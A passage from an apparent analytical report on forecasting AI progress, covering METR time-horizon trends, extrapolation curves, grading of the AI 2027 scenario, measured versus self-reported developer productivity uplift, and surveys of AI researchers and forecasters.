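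No period is obviously the right one to fit. A long period includes more data, but much of it comes from models such as GPT-2, which companies trained very differently from today's. A short one reflects current methods but depends on a few models and may capture a temporary burst. *METR Time Horizons* argued that the fast pace was such a burst, caused by companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning. On this view, progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once this spending made up a sizable share of their computing budgets, because a large budget item is much harder to multiply tenfold than a small one. The argument is reasonable, but METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown yet.

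### Exponential or faster than exponential

In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Some forecasters expect time horizons to grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes 10% less than its predecessor, then

time for n doublings = D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

With D at 3.6 months, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to 2,000 in 16 months instead of 20, a small difference given the other uncertainties. But at the upper end of Lifland's range for a superhuman programmer, a horizon of 1,200 working years, the wait falls from 57 months to 29. As n grows, the formula approaches a limit of 36 months, so AI would reach any threshold within three years. The choice of curve therefore matters most to forecasters who think the required horizon is far above the current one.

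The main argument for superexponential growth is that long tasks may require few skills beyond those needed for shorter ones. As Todd explains it, a model that has learned to plan and correct its own errors well enough for a project of several weeks should also be able to do one of several months. A reader of Todd's post replied that this isn't true of people, since a junior programmer who can build a major feature with little supervision isn't necessarily ready to guide a million-line project for years.

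Cotra offers a different reason to expect a speedup. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but they can divide a month's work fairly well, and a year's work nearly always. If that holds generally, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by assigning parts to one another. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. Still, AI agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, so they may be able to divide work that people can't.

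These arguments mostly concern tasks longer than anyone has reliably measured, so past data can test them only indirectly. METR compared curves on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve that levels off. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so until growth slows, tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

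A curve can fit past data well and still predict badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tested eight curves on data that hadn't been used to fit them. The researchers fitted each curve to the earliest results, measured its error over the following six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. They did this for four measures: the ECI, METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML.

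The best predictor on the first three measures used one straight line for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and another for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line means steady exponential growth, so for METR's horizons this result favours a single switch to faster exponential growth over growth that keeps accelerating. However, several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch AI says it can't determine the growth rate precisely.

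WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their training on work under those conditions. Its results also cover only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so a change in the trend could easily have gone undetected.

The horizon scale could also create an apparent speedup. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, so a steadily improving model should cross that range quickly. METR estimates a horizon of under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Some of the fast growth since 2024 may therefore come from crossing this range. But horizons have kept growing fast well beyond 30 minutes, where Fithian's curve is close to a straight line, so this can't explain all of the speedup.

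### How earlier extrapolations turned out

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. At the time, the best model had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised this slightly in case progress had sped up. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours.

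By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is now estimated at 40 hours, at the top of the range Cotra gave in January and well below the March guess. The comparison is loose because METR has changed its tasks again, and the year isn't quite over.

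A forecaster who extrapolated the pace since 2024 on METR's old tasks would have predicted about 60 hours for the end of December, which looks closer than either of Cotra's figures. Cotra gave too much weight to the years before 2024 in her January forecast. In her March guess, she may have given too much weight to a few impressive projects, which she described as very precisely specified.

Another extrapolation failed more quickly. Researchers measured the length of tasks that models can do without writing out any reasoning, using models released from 2019 to April 2026. Their median forecast was that this time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released within months of the forecast, probably manages 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is uncertain because the model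 solved nearly all of the tasks, but even the low end of the paper's wider range, 8 minutes, exceeds the forecast for 2028.

Over shorter periods, extrapolation has sometimes been accurate. Earlier in 2026, *METR Benchmarking* projected from the recent trend that models would reach week-long tasks by late 2026, and METR's November figures match that forecast. But the forecast covered only a doubling or two, starting from a model whose horizon was already at least 16 hours.

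### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described how AI might progress through the end of 2027 and included many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each numerical prediction they estimated a pace, where 1 means progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

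OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, a leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI took six months, reaching that value in October, so by this measure, progress was about a third as fast as predicted.

Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the categories of prediction in different ways, which gave a pace of 58% to 66%, and settled on roughly 65%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the two thought these figures were a worse guide. By the summer, the group put the overall pace at about 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it used and how it combined them.

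The forecaster turns a pace into a date by dividing the scenario's waiting time by the pace. *AI 2027* had AI fully automate programming around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the date to late 2027. Superintelligence, which the scenario placed at the end of 2027, moves to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected companies' computing power and workforces to grow more slowly in future, and adjusting for this moved the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

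The scenario's clearest benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the programming test described earlier. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey also overestimated progress, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the actual score was 81%. But in its summer review, the group said its biggest error was expecting the public to pay much more attention to AI, when its chosen survey showed no increase.

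The forecasters' grade for time horizons is very good or rather poor, depending on whether readers judge them by their model or by the graph they published. Progress in METR's 80% horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of their 2025 model. But the graph they originally published contained an error and showed a steeper curve, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve.

The authors graded their own work and chose which measures to include and how to weight them. They published every prediction and its outcome in a spreadsheet, so others can weight them differently. They also deserve some credit for making so many specific numerical predictions. Progress was usually slower than in the scenario, but OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

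### Whether Claude Mythos Preview broke the trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, which includes internal benchmarks, the new model was ahead by about six months of normal progress. It was unclear whether AI progress had permanently sped up or one model had jumped ahead.

The size of any speedup depended on where the new trend began. Anthropic's scores had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. The new rate was about 29 points a year if the trend changed with Opus 4.5, and about 67 if it changed with Opus 4.6. The higher figure depends almost entirely on the gap between two models, and it would have been considerably lower if the second model had been announced a month or two later.

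The jump also looked smaller beside other companies' models. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch AI's index, which Todd describes as on trend for the industry. A reader objected that this wasn't a separate measurement, because the estimates were converted from Anthropic's own scores. The jump could still have been unusually large for Anthropic while leaving the model on the industry trend, since Anthropic had been behind on the index and could have been catching up.

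Todd considers four explanations for the jump. First, the result might be a fluke, or partly due to catching up. Second, Anthropic might have used unusually large amounts of computing power in training, which would bring forward progress it would otherwise have made later. The model costs about five times as much to use, which suggests that it is about five times as large, and a company can't keep making its models five times larger every two months. Third, the model might have learned general skills for long tasks, as the argument for superexponential growth predicts. Fourth, AI might already be speeding up Anthropic's research enough to cause the jump. Todd finds the first two most plausible, and Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

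METR's test couldn't settle the matter, because it showed only that Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. Todd had expected around 40 hours, based on Anthropic's index. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on Anthropic's old trend. That is weak evidence that the jump was a one-off from a larger model, because Opus models belong to a smaller class and Anthropic had little time to use Mythos Preview in developing Opus 4.7.

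Later scores count more strongly against the steepest estimate of 67 points a year, at which the best score would have risen by about 17 points in three months. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports later Epoch AI index scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. The last is only five points above the estimate for Mythos Preview. The index may understate Anthropic's progress, since Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone, but that difference is far too small to support a rate of 67 points a year.

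The milder estimate has held up better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a November finding by METR that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This is close to the speedup in Anthropic's scores if the trend changed with Opus 4.5. The two estimates aren't independent, because METR was studying Anthropic. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's estimate, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mythos Preview was most likely an unusually large step within a smaller but more lasting speedup at Anthropic. A forecaster who fitted a new trend to the two models on either side of that step would have overestimated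 the lasting rate of progress.

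## Users' reports of speedup compared with measured speedup

A bookkeeper who reconciles a bank statement with a chatbot's help can time the work, but she can't then reconcile the same statement for the first time without the chatbot. If she says that AI saved her half an hour, she is comparing the time the work took with a guess at how long it would have taken without AI. Nearly all staff surveys about uplift depend on such comparisons. An experimenter can instead measure work done with and without AI by randomly choosing which jobs people do with it. METR has run two such experiments with programmers, and in the first it also asked them how much they thought AI had helped.

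### METR's trial in early 2025

For this trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a typical project had more than a million lines of code. They received $150 an hour to do a total of 246 jobs they chose themselves, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. Before each job, the programmer estimated how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the programmer could use AI for that job. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tools, or none, and mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

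The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Beforehand they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would cut it by nearly 40%.

The programmers misjudged how AI affected the time their jobs took, but they could tell fairly well which jobs would be long. Their estimates for individual jobs correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

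Screen recordings showed that with AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the programmers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the code.

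The 44% of programmers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. This suggests that inexperience with the tools doesn't explain the slowdown, though comparisons within a group of 16 people are weak evidence, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI was more useful.

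The 19% figure is out of date because the models are nearly two years old, but the participants' mistake about AI's effect is still relevant to anyone who reads surveys. They were experienced and judged their own work soon after doing it, yet they were wrong by about 40 percentage points. Some said that AI made the work less tiring, and work that takes less effort may also seem to take less time, although Becker and colleagues couldn't establish whether this explained the error.

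### Whether people always overestimate

In an earlier trial, programmers hired through the website Upwork wrote a simple web server with or without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), those with Copilot finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at only about 35%. The job was small, standard and similar to a lot of code in the model's training text, so AI was unusually useful. Participants in both trials reported a moderate gain, although AI had slowed one group down and greatly sped up the other. No fixed discount would have corrected both sets of reports, though two trials can't establish a general rule.

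Across the wider literature, users' reports tend to be more favourable than measurements. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, 2026), a review of studies of coding assistants, found that positive effects were more common in people's perceptions than in objective or statistically tested results. The studies are difficult to combine because they measure productivity in different ways. Wittig counted 187 measures, of which a single study typically used five.

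Activity logs can also appear to confirm users' impressions of their productivity without measuring it. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the programmers surveyed said that AI had made them more productive. Logs showed that the amount AI users typed grew by 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for people who didn't use it. But writing more code doesn't necessarily mean getting more work done. In METR's trial, programmers wrote 47% more lines for each hour of estimated work when they could use AI, but still took longer to finish their tasks.

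### The follow-up experiment

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, in which ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

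An 18% cut in time is a speed uplift of 1.22, and a 4% cut is an uplift of 1.04. Kokotajlo took his lower bound of 1.04 for present uplift from this experiment. Neither of the later intervals rules out a slowdown, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing from the experiment.

Many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for fear that a coin flip would assign them to work without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Others left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one programmer finished none of the tasks assigned without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

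Leaving a few jobs out of an experiment can hide much of the time AI saves. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour jobs, and AI halves the time for two of them and saves 5% on the rest. AI then saves 14% of the total time. If the programmer withholds the two jobs where AI helps most, the measured saving is only 5%.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate how much this mattered. AI reduced working time by 6% in the full sample, but by 12% on jobs where the programmer had expected to save at least an hour. TFD estimated a saving of about 20% by assuming that half of the jobs and programmers were missing and that they resembled the most favourable cases in the data. However, the missing jobs may have been more extreme than anything in the data, such as a job that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it, a saving of 90%.

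The time spent on a job was also hard to define, because some programmers ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy. METR is considering other designs, including giving everyone the same jobs and assigning each person, rather than each job, to work with or without AI. Assigning by person would stop participants from choosing which jobs they risk having to do without AI, but it would put off even more of the people who rely on AI.

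### Why speed and value differ

Even an accurate report of speed can overstate how much AI helps, because people choose different work once some tasks become quicker. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who writes four documents and four pieces of code in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time needed for code. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, so produces four documents and eight pieces of code.

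The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.5. If the engineer divides the time sensibly, the uplift in the value of the work lies between these figures:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

To calculate the exact uplift in value, METR has to assume how much documents and code are worth in combination. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code, that value rises from √16 to √32, an uplift of 1.41. METR also considers a case in which AI cuts the time a piece of code takes from five hours to one.

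| Measure of uplift | Code twice as fast | Code five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| On old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| In value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| On new tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

The gap between speed and value therefore widens as AI improves. It is widest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. For example, a bookkeeper might have AI build an interactive chart of three years of stationery spending, which she would never have made by hand because it would have taken two days. If she reports saving two days, she is right about how much faster AI made the work, but the owner has gained very little.

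METR's ranking of the three measures assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time accordingly. The 2025 trial suggests that they often don't know, and METR says the order could reverse in practice.

### What 349 technical workers reported

In its early 2026 survey, METR asked people about both speed and value. For example, it asked how many months they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would need to replace them. The median answers METR reports were between 1.4 and 2 for the three questions about value, and 3 for the question about speed. One would expect some of this difference if people were taking on less valuable work that takes less effort.

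On one of the value questions, respondents also gave a median of 1.3 for March 2025 and an expected 2.5 for March 2027. The March 2025 figure is close to what the programmers in METR's first trial believed at about that time, when AI was slowing them down. So people can give answers of this size even when AI hasn't helped them at all. The survey respondents may still have been right, because the two groups did different work.

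METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew about the trial and corrected for it, although they may have overcorrected, or their work may have suited AI less.

METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported an uplift of 10 or more on at least two value questions. It could examine public work that two of them had done with AI, and was confident that both had exaggerated. It doubted two others because their descriptions didn't match what it knew of current agents. One person seemed to have agents doing a great deal of productive work, though METR thought this had increased the quantity of work more than its value. The remaining two hadn't given enough detail to judge.

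### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

Forecasters pay particular attention to Anthropic's surveys, because its staff use new models early and work on AI itself. The published results rose quickly.

| Date | Respondents | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 on average |
| February 2026 | 16 technical staff | median 2, mean 2.5 |
| April 2026 | about 130 staff | geometric mean about 4 |

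In the August survey, described by Anthropic (2025), staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it. They recalled that the gain had been 20% a year earlier. The company reported that engineers merged 67% more code changes per day after adopting Claude Code. But staff said that 27% of their work with Claude wouldn't have been done without it, so some of the extra output was probably of low value.

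In response to METR's trial, Anthropic pointed out that its staff tended not to give Claude the kinds of work on which METR had found a slowdown. Better choice of tasks may well explain part of the difference, but the programmers in METR's trial could also choose not to use AI when they didn't expect it to help, and they still lost time.

In February, Anthropic asked 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6 and received speedup estimates from 1.3x to 8x. These were lower than in its previous surveys, which had concentrated on heavy users, because this one deliberately included other staff. Two months later it asked about Claude Mythos Preview, this time specifying a comparison with "zero AI assistance". The average estimate rose from 2x to 4x, which reflects changes in the sample, the comparison and the type of average as well as a better model.

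The meaning of the April figure is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that staff might have meant that the same week's tasks would take four times as long without AI. A much stronger reading is that AI was as useful as having every employee do four hours' work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The essay put uplift in this stronger sense at about 1.55. A credible figure of 4 would have cut its author's median wait for an Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3.

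Anthropic reports that its staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions during their first weeks of using it. When the company investigated, it found that each contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Anthropic also argues that an uplift of 4 for staff wouldn't make AI progress four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Redwood Research's author agrees with the principle and estimates that progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. The author thinks doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 5.3, whereas Anthropic suggested roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company said in August that AI had made its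 research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. That statement doesn't contradict the staff survey, because computing power limits how much staff uplift speeds up progress.

### METR's criticism of the February survey

Anthropic used its February survey mainly to help decide whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. It asked the 16 staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model already could. Anthropic contacted these last five individually and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

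In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised this use of the survey. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%", so someone who saw a 49% chance would have given the same answer as someone who saw none. Anthropic told staff at the start of the survey that it would use the results to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and asked in one table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". It followed up only with the five people whose answers suggested higher risk. One of them never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

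METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but it based this on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had automated any important science with the model. For future surveys, it recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an answer option for chances below 1%.

These flaws would tend to make the model look less capable, but questions about productivity probably make it look more useful than it is, so a forecaster can't adjust everything Anthropic's staff say in the same direction.

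### Estimating uplift from the amount of code

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate uplift at Anthropic without asking staff how productive they felt. According to the company, contributors' average daily output of merged code in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its 2021–2024 level. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI hadn't sped up the rest of their work. Under a standard economic model, in which each activity's share of time becomes an exponent, the uplift is then

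8^0.5 = 2.83

The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so AI must have sped up each hour of coding even more to produce eight times the code.

Kwa's estimate depends much more on whether the new code is as useful as the old. The State of AI quotes Anthropic as calling the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Data from METR's first trial suggest, very roughly, that programmers write 1.83 times as many lines with AI for similar work. The estimate falls to about 2 after adjusting for this and for AI speeding up unimportant code the most. Kwa settled on 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion. The method requires a guess about the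 value of a line of code instead of asking people to imagine working without AI.

### How a constant exaggeration affects a forecast

The AI Futures Project's forecast from the summer of 2026 uses such figures to predict a date. It extrapolates uplift minus 1, the excess over working without AI. Let x be the true excess now, and suppose that the reported excess is b times as large, where b is constant over time. The reported excess, bx, doubles whenever x does, so the reports give the correct doubling time, D.

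But b doesn't cancel out of the forecast date. If the milestone requires an excess of X, then

true wait = D × log₂(X ÷ x)

wait according to the reports = D × log₂(X ÷ bx) = true wait − D × log₂(b)

The forecast is therefore too early by log₂(b) doubling times. If reports double the true excess, the forecast is one doubling time too early.

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which gave a wait of about 21 months. The next table shows how the wait changes if the estimate of 2 is too high.

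| Exaggeration, b | True uplift now | True wait | Forecast too early by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 21 months | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 26 months | 5 months |
| 4 | 1.25 | 31 months | 10 months |
| 25 | 1.04 | 44 months | 23 months |

Kokotajlo had already discounted what Anthropic's staff reported. Their figure of 4 means an excess of 3, which would have given a wait of only 13 months. Redwood Research's estimate of 1.55 means an excess of 0.55, which gives about 25 months at the same doubling time. The disagreement over how much AI was contributing in the spring of 2026 therefore changes the wait by about a year. That is considerable, but less than one might expect when one excess is more than five times the other.

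The derivation assumes that the forecaster states the required uplift without exaggeration. If people exaggerate both present uplift and the uplift an Automated Coder would need by the same factor, b cancels out of the date as well.

### When the exaggeration changes

A growing bias makes the forecast too early in a different way, because it also distorts the growth rate. If b itself doubles every B months, then

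1 ÷ reported doubling time = 1 ÷ true doubling time + 1 ÷ B

Suppose the reported excess (uplift minus one) doubles every five months, and the factor by which reports exaggerate it doubles every 20 months. The true excess then doubles every 6.7 months, so uplift takes 28 months to grow from 2 to 20, instead of the 21 months it would take at the reported rate. If the reports also exaggerate the present excess by a factor of two, the true uplift is now 1.5 and takes 35 months to reach 20.

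The bias could grow even if everyone answered accurately. In METR's example of the engineer, the excess on new tasks is 1.2 times the excess in value when AI makes coding twice as fast, and 1.6 times when AI makes it five times as fast. Staff who correctly report the speed of their new work would therefore overstate the growth in its value more and more as AI speeds up coding. This matters less for the AI Futures Project's forecast, which concerns coding speed, than for a forecast of how much useful research a company does.

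The bias could also shrink. In METR's first trial, the programmers' true uplift was about 0.84, since they took 19% longer, but they believed it was 1.25. No positive value of b can turn a slowdown into a reported gain, so a constant factor doesn't fit the trial, but adding about 0.4 to the true figure does. If everyone made that error, a true excess that grew sixfold, from 0.1 to 0.6, would appear only to double, from 0.5 to 1. The reports would then overstate uplift but understate its growth. The Copilot trial, in which people underestimated a large gain, also suggests that exaggeration may shrink as AI becomes more useful.

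Changes in who answers and what they are asked can have a similar effect. The AI Futures Project judged that the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. It lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Other reports give very different rates.

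| Reports | Change in uplift | Doubling time of the excess | Wait from 2 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's published surveys, August 2025 to April 2026 | 1.5 to 4 | 3 months | 13 months |
| METR's survey, recalled from March 2025 to March 2026 | 1.3 to 2 | 7 months | 29 months |
| Anthropic's 2025 survey, recalled over the previous year | 1.2 to 1.5 | 9 months | 39 months |
| METR's survey, expected from March 2026 to March 2027 | 2 to 2.5 | 21 months | 87 months |

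The fastest rate comes from comparing surveys with different samples and questions. The two recalled rates come from people who answered about both dates in one sitting, so the wording and sample are the same, but the answers rely on memory. The slowest rate comes from people's expectations, and those people may not have been thinking in terms of steady doubling. METR's figures also concern value rather than coding speed, and value may in fact grow more slowly.

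METR hopes to question the same respondents again, which would show whether their reports rise as they predicted. Learning how much of the rise in Anthropic's surveys was exaggeration would require timing similar work with and without AI at more than one date, but fewer programmers are willing to work without AI.

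## Surveys of researchers and forecasting panels

A survey that combines AI researchers' forecasts into a single date is aggregate evidence, because anyone could repeat the procedure, but the forecasts rest on the same mix of personal use, published scores and hearsay as anyone else's opinion. If a survey asks when an AI system will do a bookkeeper's month-end close unaided, one researcher might remember watching a coding agent finish a week's work in an afternoon, another might remember a benchmark chart, and another might repeat what colleagues say. Their answers are also guesses about the future, unlike workers' reports of their own speedup, which at least describe work they have done.

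### AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts ran large surveys of this kind in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) contacted everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people responded, 15% of those contacted.

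One question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Another question concerned "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast for this reached 50% only in 2116.

Occupations consist of tasks, so the forecast dates for tasks and occupations should be close, but they are 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before answering the question about occupations, and this may have made them think of practical obstacles. Some may also have allowed time for firms to adopt the machines,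 although the question told them not to.

The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Half of the respondents named the years by which machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive by fixed years. The 50% point was 17 years away for those who named years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues weighted the two versions equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

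The framing effects are so large that the survey can't establish whether researchers expect machines to surpass people in the 2040s or in the next century. Comparing rounds that used the same wording is more informative. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers gave machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved only one year, from 2061 to 2060, although GPT-3 came out in between. Over the next 14 months, it moved up 13 years, to 2047.

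ChatGPT and GPT-4 both appeared during those 14 months. GPT-3 had already shown much of what was coming, and many researchers may have changed their minds only when they could easily try such a system themselves. If so, the survey results partly reflected hands-on testing, after a delay. One large revision doesn't prove that researchers had been slow to update, though, because good forecasters are sometimes surprised.

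Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in the December 2024 round, which more than 1,000 researchers answered, the median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The 2023 respondents had put this 27 years away, or around 2050. AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd may have calculated his figure differently from the earlier one, but there is no sign that researchers had begun to expect the result sooner.

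### Who answers, and about what

A response rate of 15% could allow considerable non-response bias, a distortion that arises when people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to think the bias was modest. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions annoyed them. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, and they expected machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a fully representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

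Other gaps are harder to correct. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of authors at two of the same conferences, in which respondents were less cited and more likely to be academics than non-respondents. Researchers at AI companies often see new models months before the public does, so a survey that reaches too few of them may miss recent progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

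A group that doesn't represent AI researchers can still forecast AI progress reasonably well. At the start of 2025, volunteers forecast that year's AI progress in an online survey. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, most were fairly new to the field, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, 17 years before the date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Yet AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. These results cover only one year.

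Respondents also have to forecast work they know little about. AI Impacts asked each person about four of 39 tasks, so someone who studies computer vision might have had to forecast AI's ability to produce pop songs or mathematical proofs. When Grace and colleagues asked for an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, answers most often fell into the category "Computer and Mathematical". The researchers may have answered this way because they knew the difficulties of their own kind of work best, just as a bookkeeper might wrongly assume that programming is easier to automate than bookkeeping.

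### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast AI progress and threats such as nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in those subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The organisers also wanted to see whether participants who disagreed could persuade one another.

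The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by the time of the analysis. Three of the four AI questions were about benchmarks in competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

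| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

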